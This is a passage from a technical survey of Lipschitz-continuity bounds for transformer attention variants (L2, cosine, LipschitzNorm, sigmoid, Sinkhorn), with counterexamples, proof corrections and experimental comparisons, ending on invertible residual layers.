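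The largest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix is at most its trace, so the first term in the brackets is at most $c$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is at most the product of two root-mean-square distances, one from $\bar y_i$ and one from $y_i$. Both are at most $\sqrt c$ by Lemma F.2, so the sum is also at most $c$. Since $\|B\|_2^2=\|A\|_2$, the whole row has norm at most $\|A\|_2(4c+1)$.

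Stacking $n$ such rows can multiply the norm by at most $\sqrt n$. With the value matrix restored, this gives the Euclidean half of Theorem 3.2 for one head:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\le\sqrt n\,\|W_V\|_2\,\|A\|_2\,(4c+1).$$

In the maximum norm, only the worst output counts, so there is no factor of $\sqrt n$:

$$\mathrm{Lip}_\infty(f)\le\|W_V\|_\infty\,\|W_Q\|_\infty\,\|W_Q^\top\|_\infty\Big(4c+\frac1{\sqrt k}\Big).$$

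The first bound grows like $\sqrt n\log n$ and the second like $\log n$. For several heads, a combination over the heads replaces the product of weight norms and is multiplied by the norm of the output matrix. Kim and colleagues also cite concurrent work by Vuckovic and colleagues, who bounded the Lipschitz constant by a multiple of $\sqrt{d\log n}$ in the $\ell_1$ norm.

Neither bound contains the token radius $R$. Luo and colleagues also point out this difference from dot-product attention. For 100 tokens and matrices $A$ and $W_V$ of norm 1, the Euclidean bound is about 115 for tokens of any length. Under the same weight limits, dot-product attention can have a Lipschitz constant of at least 3,800 on tokens of length $\sqrt{768}$.

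Unlike dot-product bounds, this bound also does not depend on how sharp the attention is. Multiplying all the scores by $b$, while leaving the factor $A$ in the output unchanged, makes them change $b$ times as fast with the input. But the tokens that keep any weight must then lie closer together, which shrinks the permitted covariance by the same factor, so the two effects cancel. As $b$ goes to infinity, each token attends only to itself and to tokens with the same query, without the jump that hard selection produces in a dot-product head.

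The proof still works with a mask as long as each token can attend to itself, which the mask used in text generation allows. For each output, $n$ can then be the number of visible tokens, which gives smaller bounds for earlier tokens.

### How tight the bounds are

To test the maximum-norm bound, Kim and colleagues searched for inputs with a large Jacobian norm. They used one head, single-number tokens, and weights fixed at 1. For sequence lengths from 100 to 1,000, they started the optimizer from 50 random inputs and compared the five best results with the bound. Both grew with $\log n$ at a similar rate, but the bound stayed above the search results. They suggested that the search might have stopped at local optima or that the factor multiplying $\log n$ might be too large.

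An input taken from Lemma F.2 shows that, for single numbers, the factor of 4 in $4c+1$ cannot be lowered. Put one token at zero and split the others equally between $\sqrt{1+c}$ and $-\sqrt{1+c}$, which requires an odd number of tokens. The slope of the first output in its own token is $2c+1/(1+c)$. The absolute slopes in the other tokens add $2c-c/(1+c)$, so the row sum is

$$4c-1+\frac{2}{1+c}.$$

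This is less than 2 below the upper bound at every length.

| Tokens | $c$ | Norm at this input | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.46 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 65 | 2.32 | 8.9 | 10.3 |
| 1,025 | 4.44 | 17.1 | 18.8 |
| 100,001 | 8.39 | 32.8 | 34.5 |

The Euclidean bound may be much too high. When Kim and colleagues repeated the search in that norm, the largest values they found seemed to grow like $\log n$ rather than $\sqrt n\log n$. The results varied more between starting points, so the researchers could not tell whether the search was failing or the bound was loose. The factor $\sqrt n$ comes from assuming that the same change of input can produce the maximum sensitivity in every output. In the 65-token example, only the output of the token at zero is highly sensitive. The other tokens are in two tight clusters and average over nearly identical values. The Euclidean norm of the Jacobian is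 about 5 in this example, while the bound is 83. One example cannot rule out worse inputs, so the true growth rate in the Euclidean norm remains open.

### Why queries and keys must share a matrix

With separate query and key matrices, a token's key can differ from its query, so the score of zero and the resulting 1 in the denominator of $M$ are no longer guaranteed. All the keys can then be equally far from the query, which gives them equal weights no matter how large that distance is.

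Suppose the tokens are single numbers, the query weight is 2 and the key weight is 1. A token at 10 has the query 20 and the key 10, and a second token at 30 has the key 30. Both keys are 10 away from the first token's query, so each token gets half the weight and the first token's average is 20. Moving the second token from 30 to 30.1 reduces its weight to 0.12 and the average to 12.4, so the average moves 76 times as far as the token. For tokens at $x$ and $3x$, the slope of this average with respect to the second token is $1/2-x^2$, whose magnitude grows without limit as $x$ increases. The factor $A$ is a non-zero number in this example, so it cannot remove the growth.

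Lemma F.1 of Kim and colleagues extends this to vectors, assuming that the key matrix has full rank and differs from the query matrix. The construction places the keys of all the other tokens directly opposite token $i$'s own key, on the far side of token $i$'s query and at the same distance from it. The weights are then all $1/n$, while the distance can be as large as we like. The growing term in the lemma's last formula is too large by a factor of $n-1$, but the correct term is still unbounded.

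If the query and key weights differ at all, the attention has no global Lipschitz constant, although a small difference matters only for very large tokens. With a query weight of 1.01 and a key weight of 1, tokens at 1,000 and 1,020 give a slope of about −100, the same as tokens at 10 and 30 gave in the earlier example.

The same problem arises when the query does not come from one of the tokens. In *On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions and Neural Networks*, Nikolentzos and Skianis (2025) found that switching to L2 scores does not make attention Lipschitz when it summarizes a set of vectors using a single learned query. For example, if the query is zero and the two tokens are $t$ and $-t$, the tokens have equal weights, and the derivative of their weighted average with respect to the first token is $1/2-t^2$, which is unbounded as $t$ grows.

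Tying removes this failure but limits what a head can do. A token's score with itself is always zero, the highest possible score, so the token never gives any other single token more weight than it gives itself, though the others combined can outweigh it. A dot-product head can put nearly all of a token's weight on a different token, such as the word that a pronoun refers to. A tied head's scores are also symmetric, because the distance from token $i$ to token $j$ equals the distance from $j$ to $i$.

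### Why the output needs the factor A

When $k<d$, two tokens that differ by a vector in the null space of the query matrix have the same query and the same key, so the attention weight between them is the same no matter how far apart they are.

Suppose the tokens lie in a plane and the scores depend only on the first coordinate. For the tokens $(0,0)$, $(1,t)$ and $(-1,-t)$, the first token has weights of about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21 for every $t$. Increasing the first token's first coordinate shifts weight from the third token to the second, which raises the second coordinate of the weighted average at a rate of about $0.85\,t$. This growth is slower than the quadratic growth of dot-product attention, but it is still unbounded, so no finite Lipschitz constant exists.

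Multiplying by $A$ deletes the second coordinate from the output. Kim and colleagues argue that the extra factor does little harm in practice because the head applies a free value matrix afterwards. This is true if $k=d$ and $W_Q$ is invertible, since the value matrix can then undo $A$, although doing so increases the norm in the bound. If $k<d$, no value matrix can recover what $A$ has deleted, so the head can pass on only the features that it uses to compare tokens. For example, it cannot select a token by its position and copy information about its meaning from directions that the scores ignore.

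Several heads can make up for some of this loss. The language models Kim and colleagues trained have width 512 and eight heads of size 64, so eight different query matrices could together cover every direction. None of their experiments isolates the effect of $A$, so we don't know how much it reduces accuracy.

### What L2 attention costs in practice

L2 attention needs little extra computation. An implementation can expand the squared distance and compute all the scores from one matrix product and the lengths of the queries and keys. In tests by Kim and colleagues, a training epoch with a five-layer transformer took 110 seconds with dot products, 115 with untied L2 attention and 108 with tied L2 attention. These differences are small and go in both directions, so they are probably noise. A version that also divided its output by the theoretical bound took 127 seconds. All of these models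 processed at most 288 characters at a time.

Kim and colleagues used the same models to measure how much each change reduces accuracy. They trained the models to predict the next character of text from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English sentences, and tuned the dropout rate and learning-rate schedule separately for each kind of model. They measured the negative log-likelihood on held-out text, which is lower for better predictions.

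The best LSTM baseline, an older recurrent design, reached about 1.0. Dot-product transformers with three to five layers did slightly better. Replacing dot products with L2 distances while keeping the queries and keys separate gave very similar results. Tying the queries and keys made the predictions slightly worse.

Tying also removes parameters, which could have explained the loss. But doubling the number of query dimensions in the tied model, which gave it as many parameters as the untied one, did not help. This suggests that the restriction itself limits the model. A plausible reason is that each token must weight itself at least as heavily as any other, though the experiment did not test this.

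The untied version matched dot-product attention, but it is not Lipschitz. Only the tied version has the guarantee, and tying slightly reduces performance. *LipsFormer* (2023) cites both the tying requirement and the performance loss in arguing for cosine-based scores. However, the evidence for the size of the loss is limited. It comes from shallow models trained on one small dataset, and Kim and colleagues show the tuned results only as training curves, without quantifying the difference.

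### Use in image generators

The best-known later uses of L2 attention are in generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains a generator, which produces images, against a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. Limiting the discriminator's Lipschitz constant is a common way to stabilize this training.

*ViTGAN* (2021) builds both the generator and the discriminator from vision transformers and uses L2 attention in the discriminator. This attention ties the queries and keys but leaves out the factor $A$. The tokens have width 384 and the heads have size 64, so each head's scores do not depend on at least 320 directions in token space. The theorem therefore does not apply. LayerNorm still makes the attention step's Lipschitz constant finite, but it would do the same for dot-product attention.

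The printed formula also lacks the minus sign and the square. Taken literally, it would give distant tokens more weight than near ones. For the tokens 0, 10 and −10 with unit weights, the slope of the first output would be about −10, and its magnitude would grow with distance. This is probably a misprint, since the text says it adopts the method of Kim and colleagues.

The CIFAR-10 ablation gives little sign that L2 attention itself improved the images. It uses the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. The other technique in the table is spectral normalization, which divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. The improved version in *ViTGAN* then multiplies the matrix by the spectral norm it had at the start of training.

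| Discriminator | FID with dot products | FID with L2 attention |
|---|---|---|
| Standard spectral normalization | 10.2 | 168 |
| Improved spectral normalization | 8.51 | 8.36 |

With improved normalization, L2 attention lowered the FID by only 0.15, and the inception score, another measure of image quality, fell slightly from 9.12 to 9.02. With standard normalization, the L2 model failed badly. *ViTGAN* attributes the trouble with standard normalization to constants that are too small, which may make the tokens' outputs converge. The gain over the older methods came mainly from the improved normalization and from overlapping neighbouring image patches, which lowered the FID further to 6.66.

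Kang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis*, used L2 attention at a much larger scale in GigaGAN, a text-to-image model with a billion parameters. They found that adding attention layers to an earlier convolutional GAN often made training collapse, and suggested that this might be because dot-product attention is not Lipschitz. They switched to L2 distances, tied the queries and keys, scaled down the scores and applied weight decay to keep the weights small.

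GigaGAN's self-attention layer, as described, also has no factor $A$. GigaGAN also uses cross-attention, in which the queries come from the image and the keys and values come from the words of the prompt. An image token is not among the tokens it attends to there, so even with L2 scores it would have no guaranteed score of zero. The learned query of Nikolentzos and Skianis has the same problem.

Adding attention lowered GigaGAN's FID from 28.11 to 23.87 in a small test version. But the baseline lacked these attention layers and had fewer than half as many parameters, so the comparison does not separate the effect of L2 distances from that of attention in general. The full model trained stably, which is some evidence for the design, but several other changes were also meant to improve stability.

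Other papers keep even fewer of the conditions. *LesionAid* (2023), which generates images of skin lesions, describes concatenating the query and key matrices, whereas *ViTGAN* ties them. *LesionAid*'s formula also omits the minus sign and $A$. *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* (Qi, Wang and Zhang, 2023) presents L2 attention as Lipschitz with separate query and key matrices and without $A$, but by Lemma F.1 that version has no finite Lipschitz constant.

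## Rescaled and cosine attention: when bounded scores are enough

Tied L2 attention is Lipschitz even though its scores can be arbitrarily negative, so a finite Lipschitz constant does not require bounded scores. Several other designs bound the scores by dividing them by a norm or passing them through a function that levels off, but bounded scores alone do not guarantee a finite Lipschitz constant.

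### Score slope and value spread

Write $v_j=W_Vx_j$ for the value of token $j$ and $\bar v_i$ for the mean of the values under the attention weights of token $i$. If the values change by small amounts $dv_j$ and the scores by $ds_{ij}$, the output for token $i$ changes by

$$\sum_jp_{ij}\,dv_j+\sum_jp_{ij}\,(v_j-\bar v_i)\,ds_{ij}.$$

The first sum is an average of the changes in the values. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second sum is at most the root-mean-square distance of the values from their mean, times the largest change in any score. To make a single output Lipschitz, a design must therefore limit the product of that distance and the rate at which scores change.

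Bounding the scores does nothing about the value spread. Take the tokens 0, $t$ and $-t$ again, with all weight matrices equal to 1, and divide each query and key by the square root of its square plus 1. A token $x$ then has the query and key $x/\sqrt{x^2+1}$, which lies between −1 and 1. The first token still has a query of zero and gives each token a third of its attention. Its scores with the distant tokens now change at rates close to 1 and −1 as it moves, instead of $t$ and $-t$, and the slope of its output is

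$$\frac13+\frac{2t^2}{3\sqrt{t^2+1}}.$$

If the head normalizes the values in the same way, $t^2+1$ replaces the square root.

| What the head normalizes | Slope at $t=10$ | Slope at $t=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67 | 6,667 |
| Queries and keys | 7.0 | 67 |
| Queries, keys and values | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Normalizing the queries and keys reduces the growth from quadratic to linear. The remaining factor of $t$ comes from the values, which still lie $2t$ apart.

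### Why the denominator needs a small constant

The 1 under the square root matters most for short vectors. Without it, the query of a single-number token is its sign, which jumps from −1 to 1 as the token passes zero. When queries, keys and values are all normalized, moving the first token from slightly below zero to slightly above makes its output jump from −0.87 to 0.87. Since the move can be arbitrarily small, no finite Lipschitz constant exists. For vector tokens, a tiny move near zero can point the query in any direction.

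Replacing the 1 with a smaller constant $\epsilon$ keeps the function continuous but makes it steeper. For large $t$, the slope in the fully normalized example is about $1/\sqrt\epsilon$, or 316 for $\epsilon=10^{-5}$. A larger $\epsilon$ lowers this slope, but vectors much shorter than $\sqrt\epsilon$ then keep most of their differences in length, so their scores behave like ordinary dot products.

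### Scaled cosine attention

The attention in *LipsFormer* normalizes all three vectors. The normalized query is

$$\hat q_i=\frac{W_Qx_i}{\sqrt{\|W_Qx_i\|^2+\epsilon}},$$

and the normalized key $\hat k_j$ and value $\hat v_j$ have the same form. The head computes

$$f(X)_i=\nu\sum_jp_{ij}\,\hat v_j,\qquad p_{ij}=\frac{e^{\tau\hat q_i^\top\hat k_j}}{\sum_le^{\tau\hat q_i^\top\hat k_l}}.$$

Apart from the effect of $\epsilon$, $\hat q_i^\top\hat k_j$ is the cosine of the angle between query and key. The factor $\tau$ scales the scores, so they lie between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, and $\nu$ scales the output. Both $\tau$ and $\nu$ can be fixed or learned.

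*LipsFormer* gives the Euclidean bound

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\le\frac{2\nu}{\sqrt\epsilon}\Big[n(n-1)\,\tau\|W_K\|_2+(n-1)\,\tau\|W_Q\|_2+n\,\|W_V\|_2\Big].$$

The proof adds up the Jacobian blocks for one output but leaves out the factor of up to $\sqrt n$ for stacking $n$ outputs. The stated bound still holds because the earlier steps are very loose.

A tighter bound follows from splitting the change into value, key and query terms, as for dot products on bounded tokens. Each normalized vector has length at most 1 and changes at most $1/\sqrt\epsilon$ times as fast as the vector it comes from. The total attention that a token receives, whose square root multiplies the value and key terms, is at most $n$ and also at most $e^{2\tau}$. With $c$ for the smaller of $\sqrt n$ and $e^\tau$, the result is

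$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\le\frac{\nu}{\sqrt\epsilon}\Big[c\,\|W_V\|_2+c\,\tau\|W_K\|_2+\tau\|W_Q\|_2\Big].$$

For 100 tokens, matrices of norm 1 and $\tau=\nu=1$, this is $6.4/\sqrt\epsilon$, while the published formula gives about $20{,}200/\sqrt\epsilon$. At a fixed score scale, the constant stays bounded as the sequence gets longer.

The factor $1/\sqrt\epsilon$ cannot be avoided, since the three-token example reaches it, but it applies only when a query, key or value has length near zero. A query of length 10 changes direction at a tenth of the rate at which $W_Qx_i$ moves, whatever $\epsilon$ is.

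The score scale limits how selective the head can be. A token can receive at most

$$\frac{1}{1+(n-1)\,e^{-2\tau}}$$

of a query's attention, which is 7% for 100 tokens at $\tau=1$. To allow half the attention on one token, $\tau$ must be at least $\tfrac12\log(n-1)$. This is only 2.3 for 100 tokens and 5.8 for 100,000, so a modest scale is enough. At that scale $e^\tau$ is about $\sqrt n$, and the bound again grows with the square root of the length. A head that can single out one token among any number of others therefore loses the length-independent bound.

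Unlike tied L2 attention, cosine attention lets a token attend mostly to a different token, and its scores need not be symmetric. However, it discards vector lengths, so a longer key cannot receive more weight from every query, and the size of a value cannot indicate its importance. In an image-classification test in *LipsFormer*, cosine attention reached 81.6% accuracy and L2 attention reached 81.3%, a gap too small to rank them without repeated runs.

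### Dividing all scores by one number

LipschitzNorm (Dasoulas et al.) divides all the scores in a head by one number that grows with the input, and leaves the values unchanged. The scores then change more slowly when tokens are larger, which offsets the growth in value spread.

Their general theorem covers a head with $m$ outputs and $n$ tokens. Let $\tilde g(X)$ be the original scores and $c(X)$ the divisor. For some number $\alpha$, the divisor must satisfy three conditions:

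1. No score exceeds $\alpha$ in size after the division.
2. The largest token length times the rate of change of the original scores is at most $\alpha\,c(X)$.
3. The divisor itself changes slowly enough that its movement shifts the scores by no more than the second condition allows.

The second and third conditions keep the product of token size and score slope below a constant. The theorem then gives

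$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\le e^\alpha\sqrt{\frac mn}+\alpha\sqrt8.$$

The first term comes from averaging the values and the second from changes in the scores. A small $\alpha$ makes attention almost uniform, and a large one allows large gradients. Dasoulas and colleagues recommend $\alpha=1$.

When the queries are fixed parameters stacked in a matrix $Q$, the divisor is $\|Q\|_F\max_j\|x_j\|$. This case needs a divisor even though its scores are linear in the tokens, because two tokens with equal scores can be arbitrarily far apart.

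In a transformer the queries also depend on the input, and the normalized score is

$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\max\{uv,\,uw,\,vw\}},\qquad u=\|Q\|_F,\quad v=\max_j\|k_j\|,\quad w=\max_j\|v_j\|.$$

The divisor includes the lengths of the values because their spread matters too. Multiplying every token by the same factor leaves the scores unchanged. For the tokens 0, $t$ and $-t$, the slope of the first output is 0.80 for every $t$. The guarantee holds without an $\epsilon$ because the divisor approaches zero only when the scores or the values shrink with it.

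For $m=n$, the theorem gives a Lipschitz constant of $e^{\sqrt3}+2\sqrt6$, about 10.6, at every sequence length. This constant applies to the head as a function of its queries, keys and values. As a function of the tokens, the head has a Lipschitz constant of at most 10.6 times the spectral norm of the three projection matrices stacked together. That norm is at most $\sqrt3$ if each matrix has norm 1.

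One step of the proof is wrong, but the result still holds. The step bounds the squared distance between a token and the weighted average by twice the largest squared token length, but the squared distance can be nearly four times that squared length when tokens lie on opposite sides of zero. The proof needs only the weighted mean of these squared distances, which cannot exceed the largest squared token length. Correcting the step removes a factor of $\sqrt2$. The proof also applies the largest of the constants 1, $\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt3$ to all three conditions. Correcting the step and using each condition's own constant together lower 10.6 to about 5.9.

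This rescaling makes attention less selective. The number $u$ combines the lengths of all the queries, so if they are equally long, no score exceeds $1/\sqrt n$ in absolute value. With 100 tokens, the most attended token gets at most 1.22 times the weight of the least attended one. With 10,000 tokens the limit is 1.02, and the head does little more than average the values. One very long key or value also flattens the attention of every query in the sequence. In a text generator, the divisor would let later tokens affect earlier outputs unless the designer computed it separately for each position.

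### Depth experiments on graph networks

Dasoulas and colleagues tested the method on graph networks, where the loss of selectivity is smaller. In a graph attention network, both the weighted average and the divisor for each node use only that node's neighbours. Cora, a citation network of research papers, has 2,708 nodes and 5,429 links, or about four neighbours per node. With four neighbours and scores between −1 and 1, one neighbour can still receive up to 71% of a node's attention.

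Depth matters in these networks because each layer passes information one link further. In a 20-layer graph attention network trained on Cora, the gradients of the attention weights reached about $10^8$ without LipschitzNorm but remained stable with it. The next table gives the percentage of papers whose topic deep networks classified correctly on Cora and on PubMed, a larger citation network.

| Network | Cora, 15 layers | Cora, 30 layers | PubMed, 15 layers | PubMed, 30 layers |
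|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38.2 | 29.5 | 68.9 | 28.2 |
| With residual connections | 76.1 | 63.5 | 76.2 | 63.8 |
| With LipschitzNorm | 79.4 | 69.3 | 76.4 | 67.2 |
| With both | 80.2 | 69.4 | 77.3 | 68.7 |

Residual connections also provide most of the improvement over the standard network. LipschitzNorm adds several points at 30 layers, although results at that depth vary by up to 4 points between runs. Even with both changes, accuracy is lower at 30 layers than at 15. A standard two-layer network reached 82.3% on Cora, so extra depth brought no benefit on the ordinary task.

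Depth does help in a harder version of the task, where unlabelled papers have no attributes and a node has to draw on information from further away. On Cora, LipschitzNorm raised accuracy from 65.3% to 75.3%, and the best depth went from 4 layers to 11. On PubMed, accuracy rose from 63.1% to 73.3%, and the best depth went from 4 layers to 15. PairNorm, an earlier normalization method for deep graph networks, did slightly better than LipschitzNorm on a third citation network, with 51.7% against 50.9%. GCNII, a deep graph network without attention, was about as accurate as LipschitzNorm on Cora and PubMed.

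In a synthetic test, the network had to carry information from the leaves of a tree to its root. At depth ten, LipschitzNorm reached 68.3% training accuracy and PairNorm 47.8%, while all the other networks stayed below 25%.

These results show that LipschitzNorm helps deep graph attention networks train, but the theorem does not explain why. For one node with four neighbours, the theorem allows each layer to amplify a change by a factor of 4.2, which compounds to more than $10^{12}$ over 20 layers. LipschitzNorm also makes attention flatter, and the comparisons with PairNorm, LayerNorm and residual connections cannot show whether the improvement comes from flatter attention or from the Lipschitz guarantee.

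### Query-key normalization

Designers of large models limit scores in less restrictive ways. One is query-key normalization, which *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues, 2024) describes as LayerNorm applied to the queries and keys. With RMSNorm and unit gains, every query and key has length $\sqrt k$, so after the usual division by $\sqrt k$, the score is $\sqrt k$ times the cosine of the angle between them. For a head size of $k = 64$, scores lie between −8 and 8.

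This is cosine attention without normalized values, so it matches the middle row of the first table. Its sensitivity grows linearly with token size and it has no global Lipschitz constant. For tokens of length at most $R$, the same split into three terms gives

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\le\|W_V\|_2\Big[\sqrt n+\frac{R}{\sqrt\epsilon}\big(\|W_Q\|_2+\sqrt n\,\|W_K\|_2\big)\Big],$$

where $\epsilon$ is the small constant in RMSNorm. Compared with dot-product attention, $1/\sqrt\epsilon$ has taken the place of one factor of $R$.

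When a layer already normalizes its tokens, that exchange can increase the worst-case sensitivity. Suppose a token of width 768 has a zero query, and two other tokens lie at opposite points of length $\sqrt{768}$. With a head size of 64 and aligned weight matrices of norm 1, the slope of the first token's output is about 64 under ordinary dot products. With query-key normalization and $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, it is about 5,800, because RMSNorm magnifies small changes to a query near zero. This magnification occurs only for queries shorter than about 0.025, whereas a query whose 64 entries have variance 1 has a length of about 8. For queries and keys of ordinary length, normalization keeps the scores from growing with the size of the tokens or weights, which is the effect that matters in training.

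### Score capping

Another method passes each score through a function that levels off, such as

$$\tilde s=C\tanh(s/C),$$

which keeps all scores between $-C$ and $C$. In the three-token example, this changes nothing. The scores of the first token are all zero, and the slope of $C\tanh(s/C)$ at zero is exactly 1. Capping bounds the scores completely, but leaves the quadratic growth of dot-product attention as it was.

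Every upper bound for dot products on bounded tokens still holds with a cap, because the cap never makes a score change faster. A cap reduces sensitivity where scores are large, but it also makes large scores nearly indistinguishable. With a cap of 50, scores of 500 and 600 both become 50 to within a millionth, so the head gives the two tokens nearly equal weight instead of favoring the second.

### Sigmoid attention

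Ramapuram and colleagues removed the normalization across tokens altogether. Their head applies the sigmoid $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ to each score separately:

$$f(X)_i=\sum_j\sigma(s_{ij}+b)\,W_Vx_j,\qquad b=-\log n.$$

Each weight lies between 0 and 1, but the weights need not sum to 1. Without the offset $b$, a score of zero gives a weight of one half, so 4,096 tokens with that score would have a total weight of 2,048. With the offset, the total is close to 1. Ramapuram and colleagues found that large outputs early in training were the main obstacle for language models with sigmoid attention, and that a negative offset of this kind removed that obstacle. With such adjustments, sigmoid attention matched softmax attention on language, vision and speech tasks.

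They bound the spectral norm of the Jacobian at an input $X$ by

$$\|W_V\|_2\Big(\sigma_\infty+2\,\sigma'_\infty\,\|A\|_2\,\frac1n\sum_i\|x_i\|^2\Big),$$

where $\sigma_\infty$ and $\sigma'_\infty$ are $n$ times the largest weight and $n$ times the largest slope of the sigmoid over the scores that occur. The bound contains the mean squared token length, where most bounds for softmax attention use the largest. It still grows with the size of the tokens, and so does the true sensitivity. For the tokens 0, $t$ and $-t$, the slope of the first output is $0.25+0.375\,t^2$, or about 38 at $t=10$ and 3,750 at $t=100$. Sigmoid attention is therefore not Lipschitz on unbounded inputs.

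Ramapuram and colleagues conclude that the Lipschitz constant of sigmoid attention grows like $R^2$ for tokens of norm at most $R$, and contrast this with a lower bound for softmax attention, from Castin and colleagues, that grows exponentially in $R^2$. The comparison is uneven because the softmax bound needs sequences whose length also grows exponentially in $R^2$. At a fixed sequence length, the constant for softmax attention grows like $R^2$ too. As the sequence length $n$ grows, the output of sigmoid attention approaches an average of the values, each multiplied by $e^{s_{ij}}$. These exponentials are not normalized as they are in softmax, so the sensitivity of sigmoid attention can also be exponential in $R^2$.

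At a fixed length $n$, the worst case of sigmoid attention depends more strongly on $n$ than that of softmax attention. Suppose the value matrix is the identity and 100 tokens are identical, with scores far above $\log 100$. Every sigmoid weight is then close to 1, so each output is about the sum of the 100 values, and moving all the tokens together moves the outputs about 100 times as far. Softmax attention has a local Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 on the same tokens. Its weights sum to one, so a change in scores affects the output only through differences between values, whereas in sigmoid attention the effect depends on the full size of the values.

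*Better Models, Faster Training* (Sadashivaiah, Dasoulas and colleagues, 2026) uses sigmoid attention in models of gene activity in single cells. Several regulators can act on a gene at once, and sigmoid weights let a token attend strongly to all of them. The paper attributes better stability to the sigmoid's derivative, which never exceeds 1/4. Luo and colleagues confirm this bound, correcting an older value of 1. But like the softmax's bound of 1/2, the sigmoid's bound doesn't account for the dot products or the values.

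In their stress test, they trained models with 160 million parameters on sequences of 8,000 tokens, without the usual limit on gradient size. The softmax model's gradients grew by four orders of magnitude and its training diverged, while the sigmoid model stayed stable. This is good evidence that the choice of attention function affected stability in that set-up, but it cannot be evidence for a global Lipschitz constant, since neither model has one.

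### Sinkhorn attention

The softmax makes the attention weights each token gives sum to one, but a single token can still receive the attention of all the others. *Sinkformers* (Sander, Ablin and colleagues, 2021) replaces the softmax with Sinkhorn's algorithm, which alternately rescales the rows and columns of the weight matrix until every row and column sums to one. The paper reports that ordinary attention matrices move towards this form during training, and that using Sinkhorn's algorithm improves accuracy on vision and language tasks.

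Every token receives a total attention of exactly 1, so the weight matrix has spectral norm 1 and the value term no longer grows with $\sqrt n$.

Sinkhorn attention rescales rows and columns, which cancels score terms that depend on only one token, so the dot product $q_i^\top k_j$ gives the same weights as $-\tfrac12\|q_i-k_j\|^2$. If queries and keys are also tied, the weight between two tokens is at most $e^{-\|q_i-q_j\|^2/2}$. In the three-token example, the token at zero therefore also gives almost no weight to the tokens at 10 and −10. The same decay with distance makes tied L2 attention Lipschitz, but a proof for Sinkhorn attention must also bound how much the scaling factors change with the input.

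With separate query and key matrices, Sinkhorn attention can fail to be Lipschitz even on two tokens. Let the score of two tokens in the plane be the product of their first coordinates minus the product of their second, and let the tokens be $(a,b)$ and $(0,0)$. Sinkhorn's algorithm then gives the first token a weight of $\sigma\big((a^2-b^2)/2\big)$ on itself. At $a=b=t$ this weight is one half, and the derivative of the output's first coordinate with respect to $a$ is $1/2+t^2/4$, which is 25.5 at $t=10$ and grows quadratically with $t$.

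The restriction on received attention prevents many tokens from all drawing mainly on one important token. *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (2026) describes the typical effect as spreading attention more evenly, whereas the softmax concentrates it on a few key tokens. With the mask used in text generation, the restriction prevents every token from drawing on any other. The first token can attend only to itself, which uses up all the attention it may receive. The second token must then also attend only to itself, and so on down the sequence.

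### The designs side by side

The table assumes fixed weight matrices and uses the Euclidean norm. "Bounded tokens" means that a finite constant exists only if something else limits the token radius.

| Design | What it bounds | Where it is Lipschitz | Growth of the bound with $n$ | What the head gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied L2 attention | Spread of the attended tokens | All inputs | $\sqrt n\log n$ | Attending to another token more than to itself |
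| Scaled cosine attention | Scores and values | All inputs, if $\epsilon>0$ | $\sqrt n$, but never above a limit set by $\tau$ | Lengths of queries, keys and values |
| LipschitzNorm | Scores, and their slope relative to token size | All inputs | None | Selectivity, increasingly so in long sequences |
| Query-key normalization | Scores | Bounded tokens | $\sqrt n$ | Lengths of queries and keys |
| Score capping | Scores | Bounded tokens | $\sqrt n$ | Differences between scores far above the cap |
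| Sigmoid attention | Each weight separately | Bounded tokens | $n$ | Competition between tokens |
| Sinkhorn attention, untied | Attention given and received | Bounded tokens | None in the value term | Many tokens attending to one, and causal masks |

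## Invertible transformer layers

A layer is invertible if every output comes from exactly one input. One important use is the normalizing flow, a generative model that turns data into random noise through a series of invertible steps and creates new data by running the steps backwards. A flow $F$ also gives the probability density of any data point $x$:

$$\ln p(x)=\ln p_{\text{noise}}(F(x))+\ln|\det J_F(x)|.$$

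The determinant measures how much $F$ stretches volume near $x$. An ordinary residual layer, which outputs $x+f(x)$, can be one of these steps if its residual branch $f$ is a contraction.

### Undoing a residual layer

To recover $x$ from $y=x+f(x)$, rewrite the equation as $x=y-f(x)$ and apply it repeatedly, starting from $x^{(0)}=y$:

$$x^{(k+1)}=y-f\big(x^{(k)}\big).$$

If $f$ has Lipschitz constant $c<1$, every step reduces the error by at least the factor $c$, because

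$$\|x^{(k+1)}-x\|=\|f(x^{(k)})-f(x)\|\le c\,\|x^{(k)}-x\|.$$

Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the equation has exactly one solution for every $y$. The distance between successive guesses shrinks at least as fast as $c^k$, so the guesses converge, and their limit solves the equation. Any two solutions must be equal, because the distance between them is at most $c < 1$ times itself. After $k$ steps the error is at most $c^k\|f(x)\|$.

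For example, let $f(x)=x/2$ and $y=3$. The first four guesses are 3, 1.5, 2.25 and 1.875, which differ from the answer, 2, by 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Reducing the error to a millionth of its starting value takes 20 steps for $c=0.5$ and up to 132 for $c=0.9$.

Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018) used this method to build invertible image networks in *Invertible Residual Networks*. The errors in reconstructed images became invisible after only 5 to 20 steps. One reason is that they limited each of the three convolutions in a branch to a norm of at most $c$, so at $c=0.9$ the branch had a Lipschitz constant of at most $0.9^3$, or about 0.73. *How Regularization Terms Make Invertible Neural Networks Bayesian Point Estimators* (2025) reports that 10 to 20 steps are usually enough.

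The contraction also limits how much inversion can amplify errors in $y$. The layer's Lipschitz constant is at most $1+c$, and that of its inverse is at most $1/(1-c)$, which is 2 for $c=0.5$ and 10 for $c=0.9$.

For a flow, the same condition makes the determinant easier to estimate. The logarithm equals a series,

$$\ln\det(I+J_f)=\sum_{k=1}^\infty\frac{(-1)^{k+1}}{k}\,\mathrm{tr}(J_f^k),$$

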